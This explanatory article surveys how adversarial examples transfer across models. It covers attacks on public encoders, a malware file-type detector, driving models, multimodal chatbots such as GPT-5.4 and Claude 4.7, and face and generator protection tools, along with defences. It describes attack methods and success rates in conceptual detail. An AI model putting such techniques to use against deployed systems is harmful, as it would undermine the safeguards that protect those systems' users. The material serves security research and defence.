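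After the researchers fine-tuned six of the encoders on STL-10, the attack's average success was above 99% for five of them and 84.26% for the sixth, ReSSL. When the attacker had only CIFAR-10 pictures, fine-tuning reduced success on ReSSL from 98.93% to 70.65%. But these six did not include the three encoders on which the attack had done worst on STL-10 before fine-tuning. The builder's task was also so similar to what the encoders had already learned that they needed little change. Fine-tuning for a task such as reading medical scans would be a harder test.

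Most of these encoders are also small, and CIFAR-10 pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels. The attack still worked in one test on CLIP, a more widely used public model. Average success was between 89.08% and 99.73%, and the lowest single result was 67.67%. But the tasks still had only ten classes. A head with a thousand classes has many more borders between its labels, so an approximate match would probably fail more often.

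### Defences for shared encoders

A builder who knows that the encoder is public can prepare for attacks on it, but the obvious precautions do not help much. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues tested several on traffic-sign classifiers built on public encoders. They applied 19 kinds of distortion to the input pictures, such as blur and compression, and AdvEncoder's success rate stayed above 40% even at the highest strength. Removing at least 60% of the encoder's parameters weakened the attacks only slightly, and by then the model's clean accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%. Adversarial training of the head alone left the average success rate above 50%, which is unsurprising because the attack works on the encoder.

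The builder therefore has to change the encoder, at the risk of losing the features that made it worth downloading. Zhou and colleagues propose a defence, Gen-AF, that does this in two stages. It first trains the whole model on adversarial examples, but changes the encoder only slowly and penalises it if the altered pictures' relative positions differ from those of the originals. It then finds the layers that contribute least to the model's resistance and retrains them on ordinary pictures to recover accuracy. The protection is uneven, as is the attack's success. With encoders trained on CIFAR-10, the resulting classifiers correctly labelled between 34.71% and 99.71% of the pictures altered by AdvEncoder.

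Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, combine three encoders instead. Two are public encoders from different training methods, which the builder hardens by adversarial training. The third is one that the builder trains on their own unaltered pictures. Each encoder has its own head, and the more confident heads get more weight in the decision. If m is the highest probability that a head gives to any class, its weight is proportional to

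m × e^{3(m − 0.5)}

When one head has 90% confidence and the other two have 60% each, the first gets about 65% of the total weight. It would get 43% if the weights were proportional to m. The idea is that the third encoder will be most confident about ordinary pictures, and the hardened encoders about altered ones.

Lei and colleagues compared their defence, ZePAD, with Gen-AF and two standard forms of adversarial training, PGD-AT and TRADES. The table gives their results on STL-10 for one encoder trained on ImageNet.

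| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AdvEncoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.14% | 46.23% |
| PGD-AT | 22.19% | 19.04% |
| TRADES | 50.79% | 50.66% |
| Gen-AF | 68.69% | 62.28% |
| ZePAD | 82.07% | 73.26% |

A 16-point rise in clean accuracy is unusual for a defence, and most of it probably comes from ZePAD's third encoder, which is trained on the builder's own data. The undefended model relies on features from ImageNet. There is much less to gain if the public encoder already suits the task. With encoders trained on CIFAR-10, ZePAD changed average clean accuracy by +0.23 points on CIFAR-10 and −0.12 on STL-10, which is still a good result for a hardened model.

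The defence also carries over to new tasks, though it protects them less. When Lei and colleagues hardened the encoders on CIFAR-10 and then used them to classify traffic signs, accuracy under attack was 55.00%. It was 17.22% for the undefended models and 74.93% when they hardened the encoders on traffic signs directly.

Some of the protection comes from using several encoders, because an attacker who prepares pictures on one public encoder has not prepared them for the other two. In one test on Animals-10, accuracy under attack was 35.46% with no defence, 59.40% with three encoders but no adversarial training, and 74.71% with the full method. The main tests assume that the attacker uses only one public encoder, so they may overstate how well the defence works. An attacker who expected ZePAD could try to alter pictures so that they fool both public encoders, but would still lack access to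 the builder's own encoder.

Both papers also tested only untargeted attacks. Three of the researchers behind the feature-matching attack also designed ZePAD, but they published the defence a few months before the attack, and its results do not show how well it would resist a targeted attack.

### A successor trained from the same recipe

Sometimes the future model will contain no public parameters, but the builder has published an earlier version with its architecture and training code. If the builder trains the successor by running the same code again, the attacker can run it too and get a model that differs from the successor only in the random choices made during training.

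In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured how much protection this gives by studying Magika, Google's open-source model for identifying file types. Gmail used Magika to decide which specialised scanner should check an attachment, so a wrong answer could send a harmful file to a scanner not designed for it. At the time, Gmail's copy had the same parameters as the public one, so anyone who downloaded Magika had full access to the model Gmail was using.

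When the attacker had Magika's exact parameters, changing 10 bytes of a file made Magika misidentify it 90% of the time. An attack prepared on a single surrogate succeeded only 35% of the time against a model trained the same way from a different random seed.

This is a much larger drop than Gupta and colleagues found for image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. One likely reason is that an attack on 10 bytes depends on how a few specific values affect the model's output, and any of them may affect another model differently.

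But the attacker can train more surrogates with the same recipe. Even one additional surrogate helped noticeably, and with many, the attack succeeded almost as often as an attack on the target itself. A new seed alone therefore mainly protects against attackers who can't train several models.

Nasr and colleagues then tested larger differences between the public model and the private one. Changing the architecture reduced transfer further, and so did changing which parts of a file the model reads. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, and the builder can keep their positions secret. However, an attacker who trained up to 4,096 surrogates with varied positions could raise the success rate back above 90%. These choices all come from a fairly small range of sensible options, which a well-resourced attacker can cover.

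Adversarial training against changes of 10 bytes reduced Magika's clean accuracy from 99% to 97%, and training against changes of 15 bytes reduced it to below 90%. Even a loss of two percentage points means many more mistakes for a service that handles billions of files. Attacks that changed more bytes than the model was trained against still succeeded nearly every time.

The defence that Gmail now uses makes the range of possible models too large to cover. The system scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key, using one round of the standard encryption method AES, and the private model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker can train surrogates with other keys, but those learn from differently scrambled data, and there are far too many keys to try them all. Full encryption would hide the patterns that the model needs, and accuracy fell significantly as the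 researchers added more rounds. One round kept most of the accuracy and added less than a microsecond of processing time per file.

Nasr and colleagues tested this defence against an attacker who trained 512 surrogates with different keys and seeds. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. Some of those successes may not be due to transfer, because changing many bytes at random also causes errors. The defence takes away most of the advantage of having the public version, but Nasr and colleagues do not claim that it stops every attack. Examples made on entirely unrelated models might still work, as might an attack with many queries or with access to the private model.

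The same defence would be hard to apply to a public image encoder. The builder downloads the encoder to avoid training one, but it has learned its features from ordinary pictures and would not work on scrambled ones. The builder would have to train a new encoder from scratch. Nasr and colleagues also think the defence may suit file types particularly well, because these differ so much from one another, and say it might considerably reduce accuracy on harder tasks.

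### A change of version in a driving model

In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attack on a self-driving car would still work after a software update. The attack displays patterns on a screen at the back of another vehicle to influence the steering of the car behind it. The driving model predicts a path instead of choosing a label, but it processes camera images with the same kind of network as an image classifier.

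They prepared the patterns on one public variant of a driving model named TCP, then tested them in a simulator on another public variant, both in its original form and after further training. The original form followed the attacker's route to the end on all four test routes. The other version, presumably the one with further training, completed two routes and covered 89.19% and 79.00% of the other two.

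The variants were closely related. Both process images with a ResNet-34, and they differ in the size of a later component and in the parts that produce the driving commands. The test was therefore much like an ordinary update to an existing model. It gives little evidence about a replacement with no shared ancestor, and four routes are a small sample.

During the attack, the vehicle in front also monitored how the car responded and switched between patterns to correct the car's course. This let the attacker compensate to some extent if a pattern worked less well on the new version.

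## How well old adversarial examples fool newer models

A software update usually leaves most of a model unchanged, but over several years its builders may change the architecture, the training data and the training method. A photo altered at the start stays the same. In 2021, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues observed that researchers had paid little attention to whether adversarial examples transfer to future models, and tested this in an experiment.

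### From 2015 to 2020

The experiment simulated an attacker in 2015 who had four of the best image classifiers of the time: GoogLeNet, VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-50. The attacker altered ImageNet photos with a standard gradient attack on all four at once, using a budget of 16/255. On these surrogate models, top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among a model's five best guesses) fell from 93% to 0%.

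Radiya-Dixit and colleagues then showed the altered photos to 14 models that other researchers had proposed between December 2015 and October 2020. The table gives results for eight of them, counting only each model's best guess.

| Model | Date | Accuracy on unaltered photos | Accuracy on altered photos | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | December 2015 | 76% | 8% | 68 |
| ResNeXt-101 | November 2016 | 79% | 15% | 64 |
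| Dual Path Network | July 2017 | 80% | 25% | 55 |
| ResNeXt-101, weakly supervised (largest) | May 2018 | 85% | 49% | 36 |
| ResNeXt-101, semi-supervised | May 2019 | 82% | 26% | 56 |
| ResNeXt-101, semi-weakly supervised | May 2019 | 82% | 44% | 38 |
| ResNeSt-101 | April 2020 | 79% | 38% | 41 |
| Vision transformer | October 2020 | 83% | 57% | 26 |

ResNet-101, a deeper version of one of the surrogates, mislabelled almost all of the photos, while the vision transformer labelled more than half of them correctly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples "do not transfer across time" and called the attack "near-ineffective" on later models.

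That conclusion seems too strong. The transformer lost 26 points, so the attack made it mislabel about 31% of the photos it would otherwise have labelled correctly. For ResNeSt-101, from the same year, the figure is about 52%. Either rate might be enough for someone trying to get thousands of pictures past a filter. The conclusion looks better on top-5 accuracy, where the transformer fell only from 97% to 86%, but ResNeSt-101 still fell from 96% to 70%. Some of these losses may not be due to transfer, since even random changes of this size might cause a few mistakes, and the experiment includes no comparison with random noise.

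But a 31% success rate is close to useless for someone whose photo has to fool every later model, which is the case Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mainly had in mind.

### Models of the same age

The 14 models differ in much more than their dates, and even models from the same month differ in how well they resist the attack. The two ResNeXt-101 networks from May 2019 have the same design and clean accuracy, but one kept 26% accuracy under attack and the other 44%. Both learned from extra photos, but the more resistant one also used the hashtags people had attached to them. Two weakly supervised networks from May 2018 also learned from hashtags, and both have a clean accuracy of 85%. The smaller one kept 38% accuracy under attack and the larger one 49%.

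The larger of those 2018 networks also did better than every later model in the experiment until the transformer, which came more than two years afterwards. ResNeSt-101 did 11 points worse than a network almost two years older, so age doesn't explain how well the models resisted the attack.

Across all 14 models, accuracy under attack correlates with a model's date at about 0.83 and with its clean accuracy at about 0.82. Because there are so few models, and newer ones tend to have higher clean accuracy, the experiment cannot separate the two factors.

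Clean accuracy also explains only part of the difference. The ResNeXt-101 of 2016 and the ResNeSt-101 of 2020 both label 79% of unaltered photos correctly, but the older network labeled 15% of the altered photos correctly and the newer one 38%. Among the nine convolutional networks trained without hashtags or semi-supervised learning, accuracy under attack rose fairly steadily over time, from 8% to 38%, while clean accuracy hardly improved. Several of the later ones have attention mechanisms, which let a network give some of its features more weight than others. None of the four surrogates had them. The trend probably reflects many small changes in design and training.

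The attack was also weak by current standards. It used four surrogates but no other refinements that improve transfer, such as momentum or random resizing.

### Better attacks on an old network

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests many attacks prepared on a single ResNet-50, a design from 2015. The table shows three of its results, broken down by target. Higher numbers mean a more successful attack, and the budget is again 16/255.

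| Target | Year of design | Ten plain steps | Momentum with random resizing (DIM) | Random transformations and nearby inputs (OPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 36.5% | 71.0% | 98.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 2015 | 17.7% | 57.1% | 98.7% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 2018 | 33.6% | 66.2% | 98.6% |
| ViT | 2020 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 90.6% |
| PiT | 2021 | 11.7% | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Visformer | 2021 | 14.4% | 49.5% | 97.1% |
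| Swin | 2021 | 15.7% | 45.3% | 96.3% |

The plain attack hardly did better on Inception-v3, from the same year as the surrogate, than on Swin, from six years later. It did almost twice as well on MobileNet-v2, which is three years newer than Inception-v3. (MobileNet-v2 is a small network that makes more mistakes anyway, so this comparison slightly exaggerates the difference.)

In every column, attacks from an older network fool ViT, the oldest of the four transformers, less often than the other three. ViT is also the least like a convolutional network, since it cuts the picture into patches and lets every patch interact with every other from the first layer. The three later designs bring back some features of the older convolutional networks: PiT gradually shrinks the picture from layer to layer, Swin starts by letting patches interact only within small neighbourhoods, and Visformer uses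 convolutions.

With OPS, the same 2015 network is enough to fool ViT on 90.6% of the photos. But transformers already existed when OPS was designed, so it could be tested on them, and the 90.6% doesn't show how well photos altered years ago work now. Random resizing was published before the first vision transformer. An attacker using it in 2019 would have fooled ViT on 27.5% of the photos and Swin on 45.3%. These two figures are a fairer estimate of how well a prepared attack works against a kind of model that nobody has seen yet.

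### A 2021 model against GPT-4.1 and GPT-5

An attacker's upcoming target today may well be a chatbot that accepts images. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prepared attacks on ALBEF, a 2021 model that matches pictures with captions, and tried them on several generations of OpenAI's models. They replaced one word in each caption and altered the picture within a budget of 2/255, an eighth of the budget in the ImageNet experiment. They asked each model whether the picture and caption matched, and counted the attack as a success if the model answered no.

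The table gives the success rates of three methods. SGA is from 2023, SA-AET from 2025, and SimVLA is Ren and colleagues' own.

| Target | Version date | SGA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | 69.01% | 62.03% | 72.76% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 68.57% | 61.44% | 72.43% |
| GPT-5 nano | August 2025 | 32.92% | 17.96% | 34.57% |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 47.44% | 22.66% | 49.53% |
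| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 49.70% | 31.50% | 56.40% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 41.03% | 19.24% | 45.16% |

The first four models saw 5,000 pairs each, and the last two saw only the first 1,000 because of the cost.

In four months, SGA's success rate fell from about 69% to 33% on the nano model and 47% on the mini model. ALBEF's age is unlikely to explain the drop, since ALBEF was already four years old in April 2025. The success rate then rose on GPT-5.4, seven months later, and fell on GPT-5.5. Elapsed time does not predict that pattern, though GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 are also larger than the nano and mini models.

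A more serious problem with these numbers is that the method allows any replacement word. If "a dog catches a ball" becomes "a dog catches a car", a model that answers "mismatch" is right. Ren and colleagues told the models to overlook small differences, but they do not report how often the models rejected unaltered pairs or pairs in which only the caption had changed. Some of the gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may therefore come from how strictly each model judges captions.

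Other results in the paper suggest that changes to the captions accounted for much of the attacks' success. When attacks prepared on ALBEF were used against one version of CLIP, changing a word in the caption broke 29.20% of the matches between pictures and captions. Adding a plain attack on the picture raised this only to 29.82%.

Larger changes to the pictures helped the attack more when the target resembled ALBEF. Ren and colleagues also attacked TCL, which, like ALBEF, combines picture and text in a single network, whereas CLIP processes them separately. When they raised the limit on changes to the pictures from 1/255 to 16/255, SimVLA's success rate rose from 46.26% to 91.04% on TCL and from 47.61% to 72.15% on CLIP. CLIP came out in the same year as ALBEF, so age can't explain its greater resistance to the altered pictures.

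An attacker who chose between SA-AET and SGA by testing them on CLIP would also have picked the less effective one for the OpenAI models. SA-AET beat SGA on CLIP, by 37.81% to 32.39%, but did worse on all six OpenAI models.

### Models released in 2026

Other researchers have altered only the picture, which gives cleaner evidence. In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) altered pictures within a budget of 16/255 so that chatbots would describe a different picture the attacker had chosen. They prepared the altered pictures on public image encoders, without sending any to the target chatbots. Each chatbot then described both the altered picture and the chosen one, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating above 0.5 counted as a success.

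The comparison covered eight methods, tested on two model versions from each of three companies. The table gives results for three of the methods, with the older version first.

| Versions compared | M-Attack | MPCAttack | PRAF-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, then GPT-5.4 | 68.1%, then 23.0% | 87.9%, then 38.3% | 92.5%, then 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, then Gemini 3.1 | 44.2%, then 27.9% | 72.9%, then 62.5% | 81.3%, then 70.2% |
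| Claude 4.6, then Claude 4.7 | 44.2%, then 52.7% | 67.1%, then 72.4% | 69.2%, then 76.5% |

For all six methods that worked at all, the newer GPT and Gemini models were harder to fool, but the newer Claude model was easier. The rise for Claude also appears at a stricter threshold of 0.8, where PRAF-Attack's success rate was 25.0% on Claude 4.6 and 30.7% on Claude 4.7. On GPT-5.4, the success rate was much lower at the stricter threshold, at 17.7%, so many of the successes at the lenient threshold were loose matches. Wang, Ma and colleagues point out that model updates do not necessarily make a model more robust.

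From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, M-Attack lost two thirds of its success rate, while PRAF-Attack, the better method, lost about one third. But Wang, Ma and colleagues, who created PRAF-Attack, compared versions of it on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, among other models, while developing it. An attacker working before those models were released would not have that advantage. The targets' answers were not used to alter any of the pictures, but they may have influenced the method's design.

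M-Attack had no such help, since it came out in March 2025, about a year before OpenAI released GPT-5.4, and relies on public encoders that were already available. Someone could therefore have made much the same images a year in advance. The success rates of 23.0% on GPT-5.4, 27.9% on Gemini 3.1 and 44.2% on Claude 4.6 are probably the best available estimates of how well a good attack from early 2025 would have worked against the models of early 2026.

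Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, which tested attacks on ten leading models using three versions of CLIP as surrogates. M-Attack averaged 36.2%, and FOA-Attack, from May 2025, averaged 44.0%. Their M-Attack figures for individual models, such as 38.2% on Gemini 3.1, differ from those of Wang, Ma and colleagues by up to about ten points, so small differences between studies mean little.

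O-Attack, Nie and colleagues' method, had an average success rate of 77.1% with the same three surrogates. It did not query the targets while altering the pictures, though it used captions that a GPT model had written for the unaltered ones. On GPT-5.4, it succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 29.1% for M-Attack. These results are strong evidence that old public models still share weaknesses with the latest commercial ones, since the original CLIP came out in January 2021, though the largest of the three versions is newer. Nie and colleagues also found that having the chatbots reason for longer did not reliably defend against the attack and sometimes made it more effective.

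Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) extended FOA-Attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, partly by varying the picture's brightness and colour balance during the attack. They report that the new version consistently did better than earlier attacks on both open and closed models. As with O-Attack, this shows what an attacker can achieve with current methods after the target models are released, but not how FOA-Attack's original pictures from 2025 would do on the same models.

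Old adversarial examples likely transfer to newer chatbots partly because, as Jia and colleagues note, many chatbots use pre-trained encoders such as CLIP to turn a picture into features for the language model. The companies do not disclose which encoders their own systems use. But if a 2026 model has an encoder trained in much the same way as CLIP, it may still be similar to a 2021 model in the respect that matters for the attack.

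### What decides whether an example survives

When old adversarial examples fail on newer models, the cause is changes in architecture, data and training rather than the passage of time itself. If a company trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet today, following the 2015 recipe, the photos from the 2015 attack would presumably fool it about as often as they fooled the original. A model's date is only a rough guide to how much has changed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out four months apart but differed greatly, at least on Ren and colleagues' measure, whereas CLIP is still of some use as a surrogate after five years.

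Architecture is the longest-studied explanation for why some attacks transfer better than others. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared ResNets, DenseNets and VGG networks and found that attacks succeeded much more often between similar designs. It also found that an attack may transfer well from one model to another but badly in the opposite direction, especially if their architectures differ. In Ren and colleagues' results, for example, SimVLA succeeded on 52.52% of pairs from ALBEF to CLIP, but on only 22.00% from CLIP to ALBEF. "Distance" between models is therefore a loose term, because a real distance would be the same in both directions.

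How a model was trained can matter more than its architecture. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, OPS fooled each of the ordinary networks on more than 90% of the photos but the adversarially trained one on only 60.9%. Even the weakest attacks fooled that model about 40% of the time, which suggests that it would have misclassified most of that 60.9% without any attack. Shared training can also make up for a difference in architecture. Awad and colleagues, among others, found that attacks transferred strongly between hardened models with different architectures.

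Nie and colleagues tried to measure similarity more directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). This compares how two networks arrange the same set of pictures. Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' features, with one row per picture and the average of each column subtracted. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1. Suppose that each network has a single feature and that we show both of them two cats and two dogs. If the first network gives the values (1, 1, −1, −1) and the second gives (2, 2, −2, −2), the CKA is 64 / (4 × 16) = 1, because both separate cats from dogs. If the second gives (1, −1, 1, −1), perhaps because it separates indoor from outdoor pictures, the CKA is 0. Rotating a network's features leaves the score unchanged, which is useful because a rotation does not stop an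 attack on the input from transferring.

Nie and colleagues used 1,000 captioned pictures to compare the last five layers of two CLIP models with those of two open chatbots. They measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA) and found that the most similar layers were not always the final ones. Most earlier attacks aim only at the surrogate's final layer, so they may miss some of what the models have in common. O-Attack therefore aims at several late layers at once. Its higher success rate is consistent with this reasoning, but Nie and colleagues did not show that CKA predicts which targets an attack will fool. Nobody can calculate CKA for a closed model or for one that does not exist yet.

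An attacker could still use past changes to guess how much builders are likely to change their models, and so estimate what share of a large batch of altered pictures will keep working. But *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a specific adversarial example will transfer to an unseen model.

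## Photos altered in advance against future models

Many people use free tools to alter their artworks or photos of themselves before posting them, hoping that a model trained later will fail to imitate their style or recognise their faces. They depend on these tools even though nobody can reliably predict whether a particular altered picture will fool a later model. Such alterations are the main real use of attacks prepared against unknown models. The attacker here is usually a private person resisting intrusion by the model's builder.

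### How Fawkes and LowKey work

Fawkes and LowKey, the two best-known tools for faces, both use ordinary adversarial examples. Each changes a photo slightly so that a few public face recognisers, used as surrogates, compute very different features for it.

A typical recogniser has a feature extractor g, which is an encoder for faces, and a collection of labelled photos from the web. To name the person in a new photo x, it finds the collected photo x′ with the smallest distance

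‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂

and returns the name attached to x′.

Suppose g produces two features. Alice's ordinary photos have features near (2, 1), and Bob's have features near (3, 2). Alice alters every photo she posts so that its features become (6, 5). A security camera then takes an ordinary photo of her, with features (2, 1). This photo is 5.7 away from her altered photos but only 1.4 away from Bob's, so the recogniser identifies her as Bob.

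This attack is poisoning, unlike most covered so far, because Alice alters the photos the system learns from. But her changes still have to transfer, meaning that an extractor she has never seen must compute the wrong features for her altered photos. If a later extractor places them at (2.3, 1.2), they are only 0.36 away from the camera's photo, and the system identifies her correctly. A single unaltered photo of Alice in the collection would also let the system identify her, even if the altered photos work well.

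*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) reported at least 95% protection "regardless of how trackers train their models", at least 80% when the tracker also had some unaltered photos, and 100% against the commercial services of the time. *LowKey* (2021) also reported strong results against commercial services, but warned that the tool does not work every time and that "specially engineered robust systems" might get around it.

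### A game in which the user commits once

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest between users and trainers as a game in rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. The user alters some new photos with the best tool available and posts them.
2. The trainer copies them and adds them to everything collected in earlier rounds.
3. The trainer chooses a training method and trains a model on all or part of the collection.
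4. The model tries to name the user in an unaltered photo, and the user wins if it gets the name wrong.

Both sides can change their methods between rounds, but the user cannot change photos from earlier rounds. Suppose that in round 5 the trainer finds a method that resists every tool from rounds 1 to 4. The trainer can then train on the photos from those rounds and ignore everything posted later, so it makes no difference if the user switches to a much better tool in round 6.

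In an ordinary arms race, an attacker can recover with a better attack. A spammer whose messages are blocked can rewrite them, and it doesn't matter that the filter now catches the old ones. But old photos of faces stay useful to a model's trainer for years, so one successful defence against the alterations can permanently undo the protection they gave.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with two versions of Fawkes. The original, version 0.3, did not work on a recogniser called Celeb1M. Version 1.0, from April 2021, used Celeb1M as its surrogate and made it fail every time. But when half of a user's photos had the old alteration and half had the new one, Celeb1M's error rate was only 6%. So the roughly 500,000 people who had already downloaded Fawkes could not regain their protection by updating it.

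### Waiting for a better model

The trainer does not have to know about the tools used to alter the photos. One strategy is to keep the photos until a better recogniser comes out, then apply it to them.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues simulated this with more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, they treated one celebrity as the user and altered all of that person's photos in the training set, using the tool's strongest setting. They then tested whether the recogniser could identify the user in unaltered photos. They repeated this with 20 different users and tested seven feature extractors.

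| Tool | Worked against | Failed against |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | WebFace, its own surrogate | All six others |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | Celeb1M, its own surrogate, and older models such as VGG-Face, FaceNet and ArcFace | MagFace and a fine-tuned CLIP |
| LowKey (January 2021) | All the conventional face recognisers, including MagFace | A fine-tuned CLIP |

These results are better evidence of poor transfer than of the effect of time. MagFace came out in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and OpenAI released CLIP in the same month as LowKey. Fawkes 0.3 also failed on recognisers years older than itself. As with the ImageNet photos from the same paper, success depended on how much the model differed from the surrogates. But the trainer's strategy works either way, because the trainer can try any model, old or new, after the user has altered the photos.

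The CLIP result also took some work. CLIP without fine-tuning named 83% of faces correctly, and LowKey raised its error rate to 29%. Fine-tuning on faces increased its accuracy to above 95% but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore averaged the parameters of the two versions:

θ = 0.6 × θ_tuned + 0.4 × θ_CLIP

LowKey still roughly doubled the resulting model's error rate, from 8% to 16%, but a user who is recognised 84% of the time has little protection. The researchers seem to have chosen the weight of 0.6 partly because it worked well against LowKey. A trainer who knew nothing about the tool could not have chosen the weight on that basis.

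A trainer who doesn't want to lose accuracy on everyone's photos to defeat a few users can avoid most of that loss by running two models. The system uses the most accurate recogniser first, and the more resistant one only if the first finds no close match. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone (96.6%), and fewer than 2% of ordinary photos needed the second model. It works because the altered photos usually end up far from everyone's ordinary ones. Users could respond by making their photos resemble those of another person who has agreed to take part, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that the users would still lose.

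### Training on the tool's own output

Fawkes and LowKey have to be public for people to use them, so a trainer who does not want to wait can run them on their own photos.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used the tools to alter photos of 265 of the celebrities. They then trained the WebFace extractor on the original and altered versions of each photo, labeled with the same name. This teaches the extractor to ignore the alterations. The users in the tests were not among the 265.

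Before this training, the tools raised the error rate for protected users to between 55% and 77%, compared with 8% for everyone else. Afterwards, protected users' error rate was no higher than the average user's. ICLR Blogposts' *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall*, a commentary on the paper, gives the new rate as 5% to 8%. Without further training, the same extractor also resisted the tools on a second collection, of 150 celebrities.

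Training a model to handle photos that have already been altered is much easier than ordinary adversarial training, because the alterations are fixed and the attack can't keep adapting to the model. It may even happen by accident, since many people have both altered and unaltered photos online, and a model that trains on both will learn to match them.

The trainer can also build a detector for altered photos. The researchers trained one on photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. Its precision and recall were both 99.8%, meaning that almost all the photos it flagged were altered and that it found almost all the altered ones. A detector trained only on Fawkes photos was 99.4% accurate on LowKey photos, but one trained only on LowKey photos found 43.9% of the Fawkes photos.

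Half of the test photos were altered. Altered photos would be rarer on the open web, so the precision would be lower there. If only 100 photos in 100,000 were altered, a detector with the same error rates would find nearly all of them but also flag about 200 ordinary photos, so only a third of the flagged photos would be altered. This hardly matters to a trainer, who loses a few usable photos. The false flags are more serious if the police take an interest in people who try to hide from recognition, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fear.

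### How much of the protection is lost

The experiments simplify the trainer's task in some ways, because the photos come from curated collections with the right names attached and only one person at a time uses the tool. They favour the user in other ways. All the photos are already cropped and aligned, so the alteration does not have to survive unknown processing, and only the recogniser's first guess counts, while the police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates.

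A tool could make adapting harder by giving every user a secret random setting, so that training on some people's altered photos might not help with anyone else's. Existing tools do not do this, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call it an open problem. It would not stop a trainer who waits for a newer model.

Even a perfect tool would come too late for most people, because a trainer can choose to collect only photos posted before the first tools came out and match new photos against those. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also found that a single unaltered photo could greatly reduce a user's protection, which is hard to reconcile with the 80% protection that Shan and colleagues reported for leaked photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that only legislation can help, and that the tools may do harm by persuading cautious people to post photos they would have kept private.

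According to ICLR Blogposts, the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept that no technical solution is possible. ICLR Blogposts argues for a temporary technical measure because laws take time and differ between countries. The value of temporary protection depends on what the person is afraid of. Someone who wants to avoid identification during a month of protests may gain a lot from a tool that works for a year, at least if nobody searches the old photos later, but a person hiding from a stalker for ten years gains very little. The protection may also last longer than it does in the game if the trainer deletes old photos or never adapts.

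### Protecting pictures from image generators

Since 2023, much of the work on altering pictures in advance has concerned image generators. Someone can fine-tune a public generator on a few photos of a person, or a few works by an artist, to produce new pictures of that person or in that style. This is called personalisation, and altering the pictures to disrupt it is again poisoning. Generators can also edit a single picture. Altering a picture to prevent that is closer to evasion, since the picture is the input to a finished model.

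Many of these generators are latent diffusion models. An encoder compresses the picture into features, the training procedure adds random noise n to them, and a network produces an estimate n̂ of the noise. Fine-tuning reduces the squared error

‖n̂ − n‖²

Most protections alter the picture so that the encoder produces distorted features or the network makes larger errors. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *CAT* that such protections work mainly by distorting the features. The generator can still learn from these features, but it learns an incorrect version of the picture.

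The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, compared an alteration that only enlarges the error with one that pushes it in the same direction for every photo. The first produced a larger average error (57.4 against 52.1) but protected the photos much less. One explanation is that errors in different directions largely cancel during fine-tuning, while errors in the same direction train the generator to make a consistent mistake.

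### From one generator to the next

Park and colleagues altered face photos using Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the surrogate, with a budget of 12/255. They then personalised that model and two of its successors on the altered photos. The table gives a score that combines how often the generated pictures contain a detectable face with how closely those faces resemble the person. Lower scores mean better protection. PDM is the researchers' own method.

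| Protection | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.406 | 0.454 | 0.662 |
| PDM | 0.070 | 0.076 | 0.461 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.308 | 0.338 | 0.693 |
| ACE | 0.224 | 0.313 | 0.701 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.172 | 0.191 | 0.687 |

Nearly all the protection carries over to SD 2.1, but none of the older methods has any effect on SDXL, which has a different encoder and main network. PDM still lowers the score on SDXL by about 30%. But SDXL is better at reproducing faces to begin with, so the person is more exposed with PDM on SDXL (a score of 0.461) than with no protection on SD 1.5 (0.406).

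Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, found a similar pattern for editing. They used SD 1.5 to prepare six kinds of protection and tested them on 2,100 editing tasks. The protections disrupted SD 2.0 about as much as SD 1.5, but five other editors, including ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Pro, edited protected pictures just as well as unprotected ones. The evidence for these five is a few examples, not the full set of tasks.

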